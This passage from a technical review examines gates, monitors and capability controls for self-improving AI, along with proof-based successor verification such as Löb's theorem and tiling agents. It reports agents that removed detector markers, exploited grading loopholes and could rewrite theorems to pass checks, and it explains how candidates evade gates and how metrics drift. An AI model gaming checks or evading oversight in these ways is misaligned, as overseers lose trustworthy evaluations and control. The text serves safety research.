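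The argument that no such gate exists needs several assumptions. The constraint must concern what programs do, and some programs must meet it while others break it. Candidates must be able to run a copy of the gate and act on its verdict. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, identify a further condition for constraints on what a program does while it runs: an extra computation at the start, such as running the gate, must neither break the constraint nor prevent a later violation. The gate must also always return a verdict, and the constraint must apply for as long as the program runs. The argument doesn't cover a rule that a program must write nothing in its first 20 steps, because a gate can run those steps and check.

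For constraints that forbid an action outright, the difficulty is one-sided. Anyone who runs an unsafe program for long enough, on the right input, will see it break the rule. No amount of running establishes that a program will never do so. Pérez-Acle compares this with two other kinds of constraint:

| Constraint | Can a program eventually confirm every violation? | Can it eventually confirm every case of compliance? |
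|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever a secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

When a constraint forbids leaking a secret, even violations can be impossible to confirm. If a program has published a word when run with one value of the secret but nothing yet with the other, it may be leaking the secret, or the second run may just be slower. Pérez-Acle also proves a general rule for constraints on visible behaviour. If a program that runs forever without doing anything visible meets the constraint, no method can confirm compliance for every program that complies. If such a program breaks the constraint, no method can confirm a violation for every program that violates it. This is because a program that has done nothing visible so far may still act later.

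A more capable AI does not change this. Kang and Kim consider a search for violations in which a trained model selects what to try and a computable rule determines when to stop. However good the model is, the search will report "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs.

### Why a gate that demands proofs misses good changes

A gate can avoid wrong acceptances by requiring a proof with each candidate. The gate always stops, because it only has to check that proof, and it is sound if the proof system and the checker are. But the checker can have faults. Kang and Kim report that a 2026 release of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed three faults that OpenAI had reported. An OpenAI agent had turned one of them into two ways of "proving" a falsehood.

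Even a flawless gate of this kind rejects some safe candidates. Suppose every candidate that never disables the log had a proof that the gate would accept. A program could then decide whether any candidate is safe by alternating between checking all possible proofs in order and running the candidate on more and more inputs for longer and longer. It would eventually find either a proof or a violation. But no program can decide this for every candidate, so some safe candidates have no proof that the gate would accept.

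A sound gate must miss infinitely many safe programs. If it missed only finitely many, a designer could add those to a list of approved exceptions, and the gate would then accept every safe program, which is impossible. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a program that the gate misses. The program searches for a proof of its own safety that the gate would accept, and disables the log if it finds one. If the gate is sound, no such proof exists, so the program searches forever and never touches the log. It is therefore safe, but the gate can never approve it. The program is only slightly longer than the gate's proof-checking code.

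Moser and colleagues prove the corresponding result for improvements: any gate that relies on a fixed proof system misses infinitely many of them. In their example, $q$ improves on $p$ if $q$ outputs 1 and $p$ does not. A test run can show that $q$ outputs 1, and if $p$ stops and outputs 0, a run can show that too. The missed improvements are therefore those over incumbents that run forever, which seems harmless for a working system. Safety constraints are a worse case because the unprovable fact concerns the candidate, so the problem can arise even when the incumbent is ordinary.

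Schmidhuber was not worried by this limit on his Gödel machine, because without a proof that a rewrite is useful, "humans cannot do much either". That claim is too strong, since people routinely accept changes based on tests, and the DGM improved without any proofs.

### What a time limit restores

Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees by limiting what the gate has to judge. The bounded score $J_T(p)$ is 1 if $p$ stops within $T$ steps and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The gate considers at most $B$ proposals and allows at most $T_E$ steps for generating each one. It runs the incumbent, then generates and runs the proposals one by one, and returns the first with a higher bounded score. This takes at most about

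$$T+B\,(T_E+T)$$

steps, or 21,000 if both time limits are 1,000 steps and there are ten proposals. The gate never returns a candidate that fails to improve the bounded score. If an improvement is among the proposals and they all arrive in time, it returns one.

The self-referential candidate no longer works as a counterexample. It would have to run the gate and finish within 1,000 steps, but the gate itself runs the candidate for up to 1,000 steps, so the candidate runs out of time. Its bounded score is 0, and the gate correctly does not choose it. With no time limit, the candidate would finish running the gate and output 1, because the gate had not chosen it. The gate therefore misses an improvement in the true score, but its decision is correct under the bounded score it measures.

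The limits can vary with the incumbent and the proposer, as long as the gate can calculate them in advance.

Pérez-Acle shows that correctness under a time limit can require a lot of computation. For any limit $T$, there is a short program that runs the gate on its own code and then does the opposite of what the gate predicts. If the gate finishes early enough for the program to act before the limit, the prediction is wrong. A gate that is always right must therefore take about as long to check that program as it would take to run the program until the limit. A faster gate must sometimes be wrong or give no answer.

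The same problem undermines the objection that Turing's result doesn't apply to real computers because their memory is finite. In principle, a gate could run a program until the machine's memory returned to an earlier state, after which the program would only repeat itself. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) considers a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory, which is tiny by modern standards. It has $2^{131{,}072}$ possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

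### Accepted updates that make the system worse

Even a gate that is perfect for the bounded score can let the true score fall. Moser and colleagues show this with a series of updates in which no candidate refers to the gate or tries to deceive it. Suppose a benchmark has six tasks and allows $T$ steps for each. A task counts towards the true score if the system eventually answers it correctly, and towards the bounded score only if it does so within $T$ steps.

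The first version solves all six tasks but always idles past the limit before answering. Each update makes one of these slow answers fast and replaces another with an immediate wrong one:

| Version | Fast and correct | Slow but correct | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
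| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts every update because the measured score goes up each time. It cannot detect the decline because slow correct answers and wrong answers both count as failures. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional evaluations with a longer time limit, which would expose the decline. They leave open how much damage a proposer could do if it adapted to the schedule of these evaluations.

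The drift in this example is limited because every answer that counts towards the measured score also counts towards the true score, so the true score can never drop below the measured one. Drift on a safety constraint has no such limit. If the gate counts each candidate's violations over only $T$ steps, it can only undercount them, and a series of updates could reduce the measured violations to zero while adding any number that happen later.

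### How much this matters in practice

These results concern the worst case, which involves strange programs. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that a short test usually gave the right verdict and that the main difficulty came from programs designed to defeat the gate. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), similarly objects to an earlier impossibility argument on the grounds that an intelligent system runs programs that are likely to finish and help with its task, rather than arbitrary ones.

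That objection is weaker for self-improvement because the loop keeps whatever passes the gate, so its candidates are not a random sample. Still, the cheating observed so far has not required anything as complex as self-reference. The DGM agent that removed the markers only had to exploit a badly protected check. For current systems, poor specification is a more pressing problem than undecidability.

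The theorems also permit several useful designs. One is a sound gate that rejects whatever it cannot verify. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives the example of a rule that every program must eventually stop. No gate can apply this rule exactly, but a gate that accepts only programs that stop within 100 steps will never admit one that runs forever.

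Designers can also change the program instead of judging it. Hamlen and colleagues describe a rule requiring untrusted programs to behave as if a secret file did not exist. Neither a check before the program runs nor a monitor that watches it run can enforce this rule in general. But a tool that rewrites programs can omit the file from every directory listing. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it. SEVerA's guards likewise replace an unacceptable output without having to predict it.

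A third possibility is to restrict the changes the system can make. If a candidate can change only one number between 1 and 100, it has no room for a copy of the gate, and the gate may be able to check all hundred versions in advance. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) recommends building systems only from parts and operations already proved safe. This method allows infinitely many safe systems but excludes many others that are also safe. The paper also recommends a fixed limit on running time. A neural network always finishes processing a single input, but an agent that calls it in a loop may run forever.

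In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive a system's next modification. He infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can remain certified as safe. The theorem does not support so broad an inference. SEVerA's contracts hold for any weights, so the model's behaviour can keep changing under the same proof. The theorem rules out only a single method that works for every system and every kind of change. His related argument about supervision is more persuasive. If a second AI acts as the gate, it is also a program with the same limits, and adding a third to check the second does not remove them.

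### Gates that consult a person

Moser and colleagues note that their theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not simply a program. The proof depends on a candidate that contains a working copy of the gate, which is impossible when the gate includes a human reviewer. A person can also use information from outside the loop, such as what a change is for, or refuse a convoluted candidate and ask for a simpler one.

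*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) gives some formal support to the idea that people can judge some modifications that a gate cannot. It proves that, under its definitions, an AI system that is accurate and that people trust to be accurate cannot solve certain problems that people can solve with a proof. The program that searches for a proof of its own safety is an example. A person who trusts the gate can work out that the search will never succeed and that the program is safe, but this reasoning is justified only to the extent that the trust is. A designer could also build the same reasoning into a second gate, which would then have its own blind spot.

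The exception means only that this proof does not establish that a human reviewer must sometimes be wrong. The reviewer may still be wrong. If the reviewer follows a fixed checklist, a program could follow the same checklist, and the theorem applies again. A proposer can also exploit a reviewer's predictable habits without having an exact copy of the reviewer. For example, the DGM change that disabled the detector could have passed for routine cleanup. A reviewer's refusal protects people only if the system abides by it, and whether a program will do so is also undecidable in general, as a later section explains.

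## How are the specification and its checker kept beyond the system's reach?

Every guarantee about a gate assumes that candidates cannot edit the gate. The shrinking error budget of the Statistical Gödel Machine, for example, works only if the gate counts attempts correctly. If the system could reset the counter, every candidate would get the first attempt's allowance of 0.025. Over 80 independent tests of useless candidates, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance could then reach 87% instead of staying below 5%, even with nothing wrong in the statistical test itself.

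A gate depends on several parts that the system must not be able to change:

| Part | What fails if the system can change it |
|---|---|
| Specification | A candidate can pass by weakening the rule, and later proofs establish only the weaker rule. |
| Checker | The gate may accept candidates that break the condition, so it is no longer sound. |
| Test data | The system can remove the cases it fails, so test results no longer predict its behaviour on new cases. |
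| Logs that the checker reads | Violations can disappear from view, as when a DGM agent removed the markers that the detector needed. |
| Record of past decisions | The system can reset its error budget, recover money it has spent or reuse a withdrawn approval. |
| Permissions and installation | The system can install a candidate without going through the gate. |

The system should not be able to read the test data either. Pu and colleagues point out that protecting only the scoring program leaves the logs exposed. They recommend keeping final approval, the source of all permissions and the means of recovery where a candidate cannot modify them. They inferred this recommendation from known cases of tampering, and designers still have to test how well it works.

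### Capability tokens and grants

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Amazon for agents that write their own tools. The harness is written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, so its developers can prove theorems about the code that actually runs. They assume that an attacker has planted text in something the model reads and now controls what the model does, so the harness has to limit the damage the model can do.

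Each agent has a grant, a record of what it may do, such as which folders it can change and which websites it can reach. A person writes the first grant. When an agent starts, the harness creates a capability token for each kind of access in its grant. A token is a value that carries its own limits, and code must supply one to every operation that touches files, the network, other programs or the model, so a tool without a network token cannot express a network request.

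The earlier rule for the DGM's file editor left the shell as another way to write files. L3M avoids this weakness by putting the condition on the operation instead of on one tool. An unrestricted shell would still bypass the condition, and L3M offers one only under a special grant that the proofs don't cover.

When a parent agent creates a child agent, the harness looks up the parent's grant in a ledger that agents cannot edit, and refuses any request that exceeds that grant. A parent that can reach two websites can give its child access to one of them, but not to a third. The parent also lends the child part of its budget of model calls.

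In the system Eisenach and colleagues describe, an agent can extend itself by writing a small Lean program, which becomes a new tool the next time the agent starts. The program's type states which kinds of access it needs. For example, a program that counts unfinished items in a folder declares only that it reads files. If its code also fetched a web page, it would fail Lean's type check. The harness offers the program to the agent only if the agent already holds the tokens for that access. The new tool may save hundreds of model calls, but it can't reach anything the agent couldn't reach before.

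They also separate the power to write something from the power to approve it. For example, an agent may edit a file of build commands, but only a person can approve the file for use. The approval stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's exact contents, so any later edit cancels the approval. Likewise, agents can propose changes to the instructions that several of them share, but only a person can publish them.

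### What the theorems rest on

L3M has seven main guarantees. All of them rest on Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, and each leaves something to other safeguards:

| Guarantee | What the theorem does not cover |
|---|---|
| A file tool cannot name a location outside the agent's folders. | Shortcuts that lead out of a folder, which the harness checks when the tool runs |
| A child's grant never exceeds its parent's when the child starts, and no agent can issue a grant to itself. | Grants that a person widens later |
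| The harness creates a token only if the grant allows it. | Forged tokens, which checks during the build have to prevent |
| Agents lend budget to their children and cannot create more. | Anything after a single round of loans |
| A program that an agent writes uses only approved functions. | What those functions do, and the software that loads the program |
| Under the default settings, a tool always goes to review if nothing can undo its effects and no token limits them. | Mistakes by the reviewer |
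| The harness can restore a file to its contents before an edit. | Faults in Git, the version-control system that stores the old contents |

For the budget, let $\ell$ be the parent's limit, $\ell_i$ the amount it lends to child $i$, and $a$ the amount it has left afterwards. The theorem states that

$$\sum_i \ell_i + a\le \ell$$

A parent that has used 20 of its limit of 100 model calls might lend 50 to one child and 20 to another, keeping 10 for itself. These add up to the 80 calls it had left. The theorem does not yet cover longer runs, in which children return unused calls and the parent lends them again.

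A descendant can have authority that the first agent's grant does not list, because a child also gets access to its parent's own Git branches, which the parent's grant does not mention. Eisenach and colleagues therefore proved a weaker limit than the first grant alone, one that also includes what each ancestor owns.

No theorem covers a whole session. The argument that the separate checks work together is informal, and there is no proof that a malicious program cannot affect the computer while the harness loads it.

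A more serious problem arises when agents improve L3M itself. The build fails if a change breaks one of the theorems, but an agent could get past this check by rewriting the theorem, or by adding a convenient assumption and proving the original statement from it. Eisenach and colleagues conclude that someone other than the optimising agent must hold the specification and the evaluation criteria, under a separate grant, and must check which assumptions each proof uses.

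### What the restrictions cost

The developers measured how these restrictions affected performance on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Claude Opus 5 attempted each task three times. The table gives the share of tasks it solved at least once and the average number of model calls in a successful attempt. When a reviewing model and the agent could not agree about a shell command, a fixed rule either approved or rejected it.

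| Setup | Solved | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, no permission checks | 59.5% | 53.0 |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 53.2 |
| L3M with a shell, disputed commands approved | 40.5% | 100.9 |
| L3M with a shell, disputed commands rejected | 43.2% | 107.3 |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% | 53.3 |
| L3M without a shell or self-written programs | 24.3% | 41.5 |

Eisenach and colleagues describe the result without a shell as about two thirds of the result with one, but by successful attempts it is closer to half (18 compared with 34). The apparent benefit of self-written programs was one extra task out of 37. Review nearly doubled the number of model calls without clearly changing the success rate, and only 2.4% of reviewed commands ended in a disagreement that a person would normally settle.

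The gap between L3M and Claude Code is harder to interpret because the developers had not tuned L3M, and Claude Code's shell could reach the network, which L3M's standard shell cannot. The experiment also involved no attacks or self-improvement loop, so it measures the drawbacks of the restrictions but not how much harm they prevent.

### When one version becomes two

Lending prevents successors from together exceeding their parent's budget, which narrowing alone does not. Suppose an agent may spend 100 units of money and produces two successors, each with a limit of 100. A gate that compares each successor's limit with the parent's accepts both. Together they can now spend 200, and if each splits again in the same way, the total becomes 400.

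Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, propose a ledger outside the system that tracks authority across all versions. Every protected action, such as a payment, must go through a broker that consults this ledger. When a version splits, the ledger retires it and activates its successors in a single step, dividing what is left between them. The total must satisfy

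$$\text{spent so far}+\sum_{g}\text{remaining}_g\;\le\;\text{original grant}$$

where the sum covers every active version $g$. Suppose the parent has spent 25 of its 100 units. The ledger might give its successors 40 and 35, and $25+40+35=100$. If the first successor spends 10, the total is $35+30+35$, which is still 100. If an operator then rolls that successor back to the parent's old code, the restored version gets a new identity and at most the 30 units that its immediate predecessor had left. Restoring old code does not restore spent money.

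The ledger maintains seven invariants:

1. Each version's identity is tied to its exact contents and its single parent.
2. A version becomes active only with independent evidence and approval, or under a new grant from outside.
3. Each active version carries a complete list of its ancestors, and nobody has revoked any of them.
4. The system can use each approval and record each expense only once. Resending the same request does not count as a second use.
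5. Total authority stays within both the original grant and a permanent ceiling on what all active versions can do at one time.
6. Every protected action belongs to exactly one version, which was active and had permission when it acted.
7. A retired version or a revoked ancestor never becomes current again.

A version that has been offline may still hold an approval that was valid when it disconnected. Under the third invariant, the broker will refuse that version's next action if someone has since revoked its grandparent, so nobody has to find the version and switch it off first.

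Zhu and Wang prove that all seven hold under ten assumptions, including that every protected action passes through the broker and that nobody can rewrite the ledger. If the system found a way to reach the bank without the broker, money could leave the account and the ledger would still balance.

Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 32 cases they had written themselves, and it correctly allowed 14 and refused 18. A simpler rule that checks each version separately was right in 29 cases, so catching most of these violations did not require population-wide accounting. A rule that demands new authorisation after any change to the code stopped all 18 violations but also blocked all 14 legitimate changes. The prototype does not verify who is sending it commands, which a real deployment would have to do. Zhu and Wang also applied the prototype to one edit made with the DGM's editing tool, but did not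 run the DGM's full improvement loop.

### Grading code that the agent cannot edit

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) uses a similar separation in an agent that works on open research problems. The agent may propose changes to its "genome", which consists of its prompts, tools, skills and improvement procedure. The grading programs, hidden test data, budget and gate belong to a kernel that the agent cannot write to.

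The gate rejects any proposal that changes a kernel file by even one byte. It then tests the candidate on familiar and held-out tasks, and accepts it only if neither score drops by more than 0.03 and the cost is at most 1.5 times the incumbent's. If a score rises by more than 0.3, the gate holds the candidate for a person to review, because such a large gain may mean the candidate has exploited the test.

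This gate graded only one change that the system had written for itself. The change raised the score on familiar tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 but cost 2.02 times as much, so the gate rejected it. All the research results came from the original genome. The experiment therefore shows that the gate can enforce its cost limit but offers little evidence about how it would handle a candidate that tried to change its own grade.

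The grading programs still had loopholes, and agents exploited them in four cases. In one task, agents had to build the smallest possible neural network that adds ten-digit numbers. One agent reduced the count to one parameter in two and a half minutes by turning four of the weights into constants in the program, which the grader did not count. A stricter count gave five parameters. In a search for planets, an agent noticed that the grader did not cap the credit for two weak kinds of evidence and submitted 279 claims of those kinds.

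Neither trick required changing the grading code. Ganesan acknowledges that two of the grading programs were exploitable for a full iteration before being repaired. In two of the four cases, the agents had described the loophole in their notes or final message, so reading these would have been an easy way to find it. Ganesan saw no attempt to read hidden data or escape the sandbox, but did not search the logs systematically for one.

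In a later experiment, an agent also wrote the grading program. The kernel tested the program on known cases, a second agent tried to fool it, and a third independently checked the final result. In one of three runs, the score ranked solutions in the wrong order, and none of these checks detected the error. The checks tested whether the program accepted valid solutions, but not whether it gave better ones a higher score.

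### Changing the proof but not the claim

*FORMATHEORIA* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller example from mathematics. It used language-model agents to turn published results about finite groups into more than 994,000 lines of Lean. An agent that cannot prove a theorem might change it into an easier one, deliberately or by accident. To prevent this, the software computes a hash of every existing theorem statement and definition before the agent starts, and again when it stops. If any hash has changed, the software rejects the work and tells the agent to restore the original.

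The agent can rewrite the proof freely. The definitions need protection too, because an agent that redefined "safe" to include everything could make a safety theorem trivial without changing its wording. The software compares Lean's internal version of each statement instead of the source text, because Lean code can change what the text means. It also rejects a finished proof that relies on new axioms.

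A gate could treat a safety constraint the same way, letting a candidate change how it meets the constraint but not the constraint itself. The hash shows only that a statement is unchanged, not that it was right. In one part of the project, reviewers sent back 11 of 14 sections after the first review, although Lean had accepted the code. If the software had frozen those sections immediately, it would have preserved the mistakes.

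### Who may change the specification

A specification that can never change is also a hazard. Agents could not change the Infinity Machine's grading code, but its operator could repair it, and without those repairs the agents could have kept exploiting it. People also need to be able to correct a mistyped limit, or a rule that no longer makes sense after the system moves to a new task. A permanent rule would suit only conditions that people are confident they will always want.

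Pu and colleagues argue that a design should specify who may propose, approve, carry out, interrupt or revoke a change. The system can reasonably propose an amendment, since it may be the first to encounter a faulty rule, but it should not approve the amendment alone. Soni's runtime applies a narrower version of this principle by letting the system tighten its policy but not loosen it.

In FormaTheoria, a separate agent may revise approved statements when two of them conflict. It must consult the original publications and keep the change small, and everything that depends on the revised statements must still pass Lean's checks. If it finds no repair that the publications support, it refers the conflict to a person. This works partly because the publications provide an independent standard. A safety specification usually has no such standard, so revising it depends more on the judgement of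 whoever has the authority to approve the change.

Under Zhu and Wang's rules, if all the versions descended from an original grant of, for example, 100 units have used it up, the system cannot get more by renaming itself or deleting its ancestry. Every active version must first stop, and then someone independent of the proposer must issue a new grant. Earlier revocations and the limit on what all active versions can do at one time remain in force.

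A gate can detect unauthorised changes to the specification by comparing its current hash with the one in the last approval. If they differ, the change is unauthorised unless another approval covers the new version. This check does not detect a change in how a checker interprets the same words. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which an evaluator evolved alongside the skills it was judging. Without fixed reference points, one of its measures eventually passed almost everything. Designers can guard against this with reference cases that neither the system nor the evaluator can edit. If the verdict on one of these cases changes and no approved amendment explains it, the checker has probably drifted.

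An authorised amendment can still be a mistake, especially if the system wrote the explanation that persuaded someone to approve it. (A later section covers whether a system will accept an amendment that goes against its current goals.) Keeping the old specification makes a bad amendment easier to reverse, but the gate must also recheck what it accepted under the amendment. It must do the same after a repair to the checker. In the Infinity Machine's main experiments, 39 of 104 runs scored higher than the solution they started from, but in eight of those, some or all of the gain came from grading code that Ganesan later had to fix.

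### Harm within the permitted limits

All these protections limit what a system can touch, but they do not show that its permitted actions are good. An L3M agent permitted to edit a project can add a serious bug, and Zhu and Wang's ledger would approve a payment to the wrong person if the amount fitted the budget and the payment type was allowed. Bad lessons can also enter through a permitted channel, such as the contaminated benchmark in the certificate-check experiment from *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026).

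Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read private code and use the network can leak the code without exceeding either permission. Eisenach and colleagues suggest splitting the work between an agent that sees the code but has no network access and another that searches the web but never sees the code. If the first agent sends the second a single message of fixed length, and the second has no other way to learn about the code, the message's length limits how much can leak. L3M does not yet enforce such a limit, and even a short message can leak a secret, since a typical encryption key fits in 32 bytes.

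## Can a system prove that its successor will keep the same constraints?

A self-improving system might approve its own successors instead of leaving that decision to a gate outside its reach. It would then have to show that a version more capable than itself will respect the same constraints. It can't do this by working out each of the successor's actions in advance, because a system that could do that would already be as capable as the successor.

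Researchers call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduces *Vingean Reflection*, a technical report by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how a system could reason reliably about smarter versions of itself. Such reasoning has to be abstract. Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Vingean reflection* (2016) gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible games, which gave them good reason to believe it would play to win.

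### The suggester-verifier design

Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent with two parts. The suggester, which may be complicated and unreliable, proposes an action together with a proof that the action is acceptable. The verifier, which is small and simple, checks the proof and carries out the action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, the agent takes a default action. Installing a successor is one of the actions the suggester can propose, so it also needs a proof. MIRI concedes that real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on formal proofs, but considers proof the best available formal model of abstract reasoning.

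Suppose the suggester proposes a successor with a better suggester and exactly the same verifier. The current verifier generally can't approve even this seemingly easy change, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Most people would approve it at once, because the successor's verifier would still let through only actions with a valid proof.

### Löb's theorem

Let $T$ be a proof system strong enough to reason about programs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Write $T\vdash\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$", and $\Box\varphi$ for the same claim expressed as a statement inside $T$. Löb's theorem states that

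$$\text{if}\quad T\vdash(\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi)\quad\text{then}\quad T\vdash\varphi$$

Löb's theorem shows that even a reliable system $T$ can prove *if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true* only for statements $\varphi$ that it can prove anyway. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

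The proof uses a sentence $\psi$ that refers to itself, much like the candidate that ran the gate on its own code. It means "if $T$ proves this sentence, then $\varphi$". Assume that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$. Then $T$ also proves each of these lines:

1. $\psi\leftrightarrow(\Box\psi\rightarrow\varphi)$, which is how $\psi$ was built.
2. $\Box\psi\rightarrow\Box(\Box\psi\rightarrow\varphi)$, because line 1 turns any proof of $\psi$ into a proof of the right-hand side.
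3. $\Box\psi\rightarrow(\Box\Box\psi\rightarrow\Box\varphi)$, because $T$ can combine proofs.
4. $\Box\psi\rightarrow\Box\Box\psi$, because $T$ can check a proof and so prove that the proof exists.
5. $\Box\psi\rightarrow\Box\varphi$, from lines 3 and 4.
6. $\Box\psi\rightarrow\varphi$, from line 5 and the assumption.
7. $\psi$, because line 6 is the right-hand side of line 1.
8. $\Box\psi$, because line 7 is a proof of $\psi$.
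9. $\varphi$, from lines 6 and 8.

If $\varphi$ is a false statement such as $0=1$, the assumption amounts to $T$ proving its own consistency, and line 9 is a contradiction. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, applied Löb's theorem to self-modification. They looked for a design in which each agent approves building a very similar one, so that the agents repeat like tiles, but the most straightforward design fails.

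Take the audit log again, and let $K_a$ be the statement that action $a$ keeps the log on. The incumbent takes an action only if $T$ proves that the action keeps the log on, and the proposed successor follows the same rule with the same $T$. To install the successor, the incumbent has to prove that every action the successor takes will keep the log on. The natural argument has three lines:

1. If the successor takes $a$, then $T$ proves $K_a$.
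2. If $T$ proves $K_a$, then $K_a$ is true.
3. So if the successor takes $a$, then $K_a$ is true.

The incumbent can prove line 1 by reading the successor's code. Löb's theorem restricts line 2. The incumbent can prove line 2 for an action only if it can already prove that this action keeps the log on. It would therefore have to go through the successor's possible actions one at a time, which is the detailed prediction the design was supposed to avoid.

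If action $a$ deletes the log, the incumbent can prove that $K_a$ is false, so line 2 becomes the claim that $T$ will never prove $K_a$. This claim implies that $T$ is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything, but $T$ cannot prove its own consistency. The incumbent therefore can't rule out that its successor will find a valid proof in $T$ that deleting the log keeps it on.

If $T$ is sound, the successor will keep the log on, but the incumbent still rejects it. The difficulty applies even to the incumbent's own future decisions. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that the agent cannot affirm that its reasoning before the modification was sound.

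The obstacle disappears if the incumbent can prove safety without relying on the successor's proofs. If the successor has only ten possible actions, and $T$ proves that all ten keep the log on, the incumbent can approve it. The incumbent can also approve a successor if a guard like SEVerA's limits its outputs to safe ones. The obstacle arises when the successor's safety depends on how well it reasons.

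### Successors with weaker proof systems

One workaround is to give the successor a weaker proof system. Start with $T_0=T$, and let $T_{k+1}$ be $T_k$ plus axioms stating that whatever $T_k$ proves is true. An incumbent that uses $T_{10}$ can prove line 2 for a successor that uses $T_9$, because line 2 is then one of the incumbent's axioms. The $T_9$ version can then approve a $T_8$ version, and so on.

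After ten replacements the system is down to $T_0$ and can't approve another one in this way. Starting higher only delays this, since 80 replacements require starting at $T_{80}$ or above. Each version can also prove less than the one before, even though the system is supposed to be improving.

Fallenstein proposed parametric polymorphism as a way to hide the descent in levels. Every version uses a theory with a symbol $\kappa$ for the number of levels that remain, and its proofs must hold for any value of $\kappa$. That value falls by one at each replacement. Because no version's rule mentions a particular number, a successor can keep its predecessor's rule word for word. The method relies on the assumption that enough levels remain for all future updates, and no version can prove this within its own theory.

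### Proof-producing reflection

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements a related idea in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). The paper describes a copy of the logic inside the logic itself. The software then builds a mathematical model of the inner copy in which each statement has the same meaning as it does outside. A statement proved in the inner logic is true in the model, so it is also true outside.

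The software can produce a theorem of the form "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$" for almost any statement, including false ones. For a false statement, the theorem means that no proof exists. This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because the outer logic assumes that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists and the inner logic does not. Such a cardinal is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sets by operations such as collecting all their subsets. The usual axioms of set theory (ZFC) cannot prove that one exists unless they are inconsistent.

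A single extra assumption is enough for one replacement. For a whole series, Fallenstein and Kumar use a nested collection of these cardinals. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file and can replace itself with an updated version. Let $\mathrm{Safe}(t,v)$ mean that version $v$, together with any updates it permits, behaves safely for $t$ updates. Let $L(t)$ be the assumption that there are $t$ nested inaccessible cardinals. The system installs $v$ only if it has a proof that

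$$\forall t:\quad L(t)\Rightarrow\mathrm{Safe}(t,v)$$

Suppose we want to show that the original system is safe for three updates. The first version it installs must be safe for two more, and that version came with a proof that $L(2)$ is enough for this. If we assume $L(3)$, the reflection theorem lets us rely on the proof, so the original system is safe for three updates. The same argument shows that $L(t)$ implies safety for $t$ updates, for any $t$. This conclusion has exactly the form required of a candidate's proof, so later versions can use the argument too.

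The series therefore never loses strength, but anyone who wants an unconditional guarantee has to accept $L(t)$ for every $t$. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that $L(t)$ holds for every $t$ if there is a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger infinity whose existence set theorists often assume. If these assumptions turned out to be inconsistent, the guarantee would be worthless. Their implementation was moderate in size, with about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proof for the part that builds the model. They left building an actual self-modifying system to future work.

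### Comparing the successor with the incumbent

The post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* avoids the need for line 2. Its agent $X$ accepts a successor $Y$ if Peano arithmetic proves that $Y$ can't lose in fewer steps than $X$, where losing could mean breaking a constraint. $X$ accepts an exact copy of itself, since the copy can't lose in fewer steps than the original.

Suppose $X$ does not lose in its first step. Then $Y$ can't lose in its first step either, provided Peano arithmetic is sound. $X$ hands over to $Y$ after one step, and $Y$ doesn't lose in the next, so $X$ can't lose within two steps. Then $Y$ can't either, and so on without limit. The comparison is exact, so it doesn't permit the gradual decline that a tolerance for noise would.

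The reader of this argument has to believe that Peano arithmetic is sound, but the agent never has to assume or prove it. However, a comparison may be hard to prove if the successor has a very different design, and the argument only covers constraints that are violated at a definite step.

This last restriction also matters for agents that trust their successors. Suppose an agent's goal is to eventually press a button. It can put this off whenever it can show that a later version will press the button, and if every version reasons this way, no version ever presses it. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox. Demski reported in *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* (2015) that existing approaches could handle both this paradox and the Löbian obstacle, but were still "by no means satisfactory".

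### Probabilities instead of proofs

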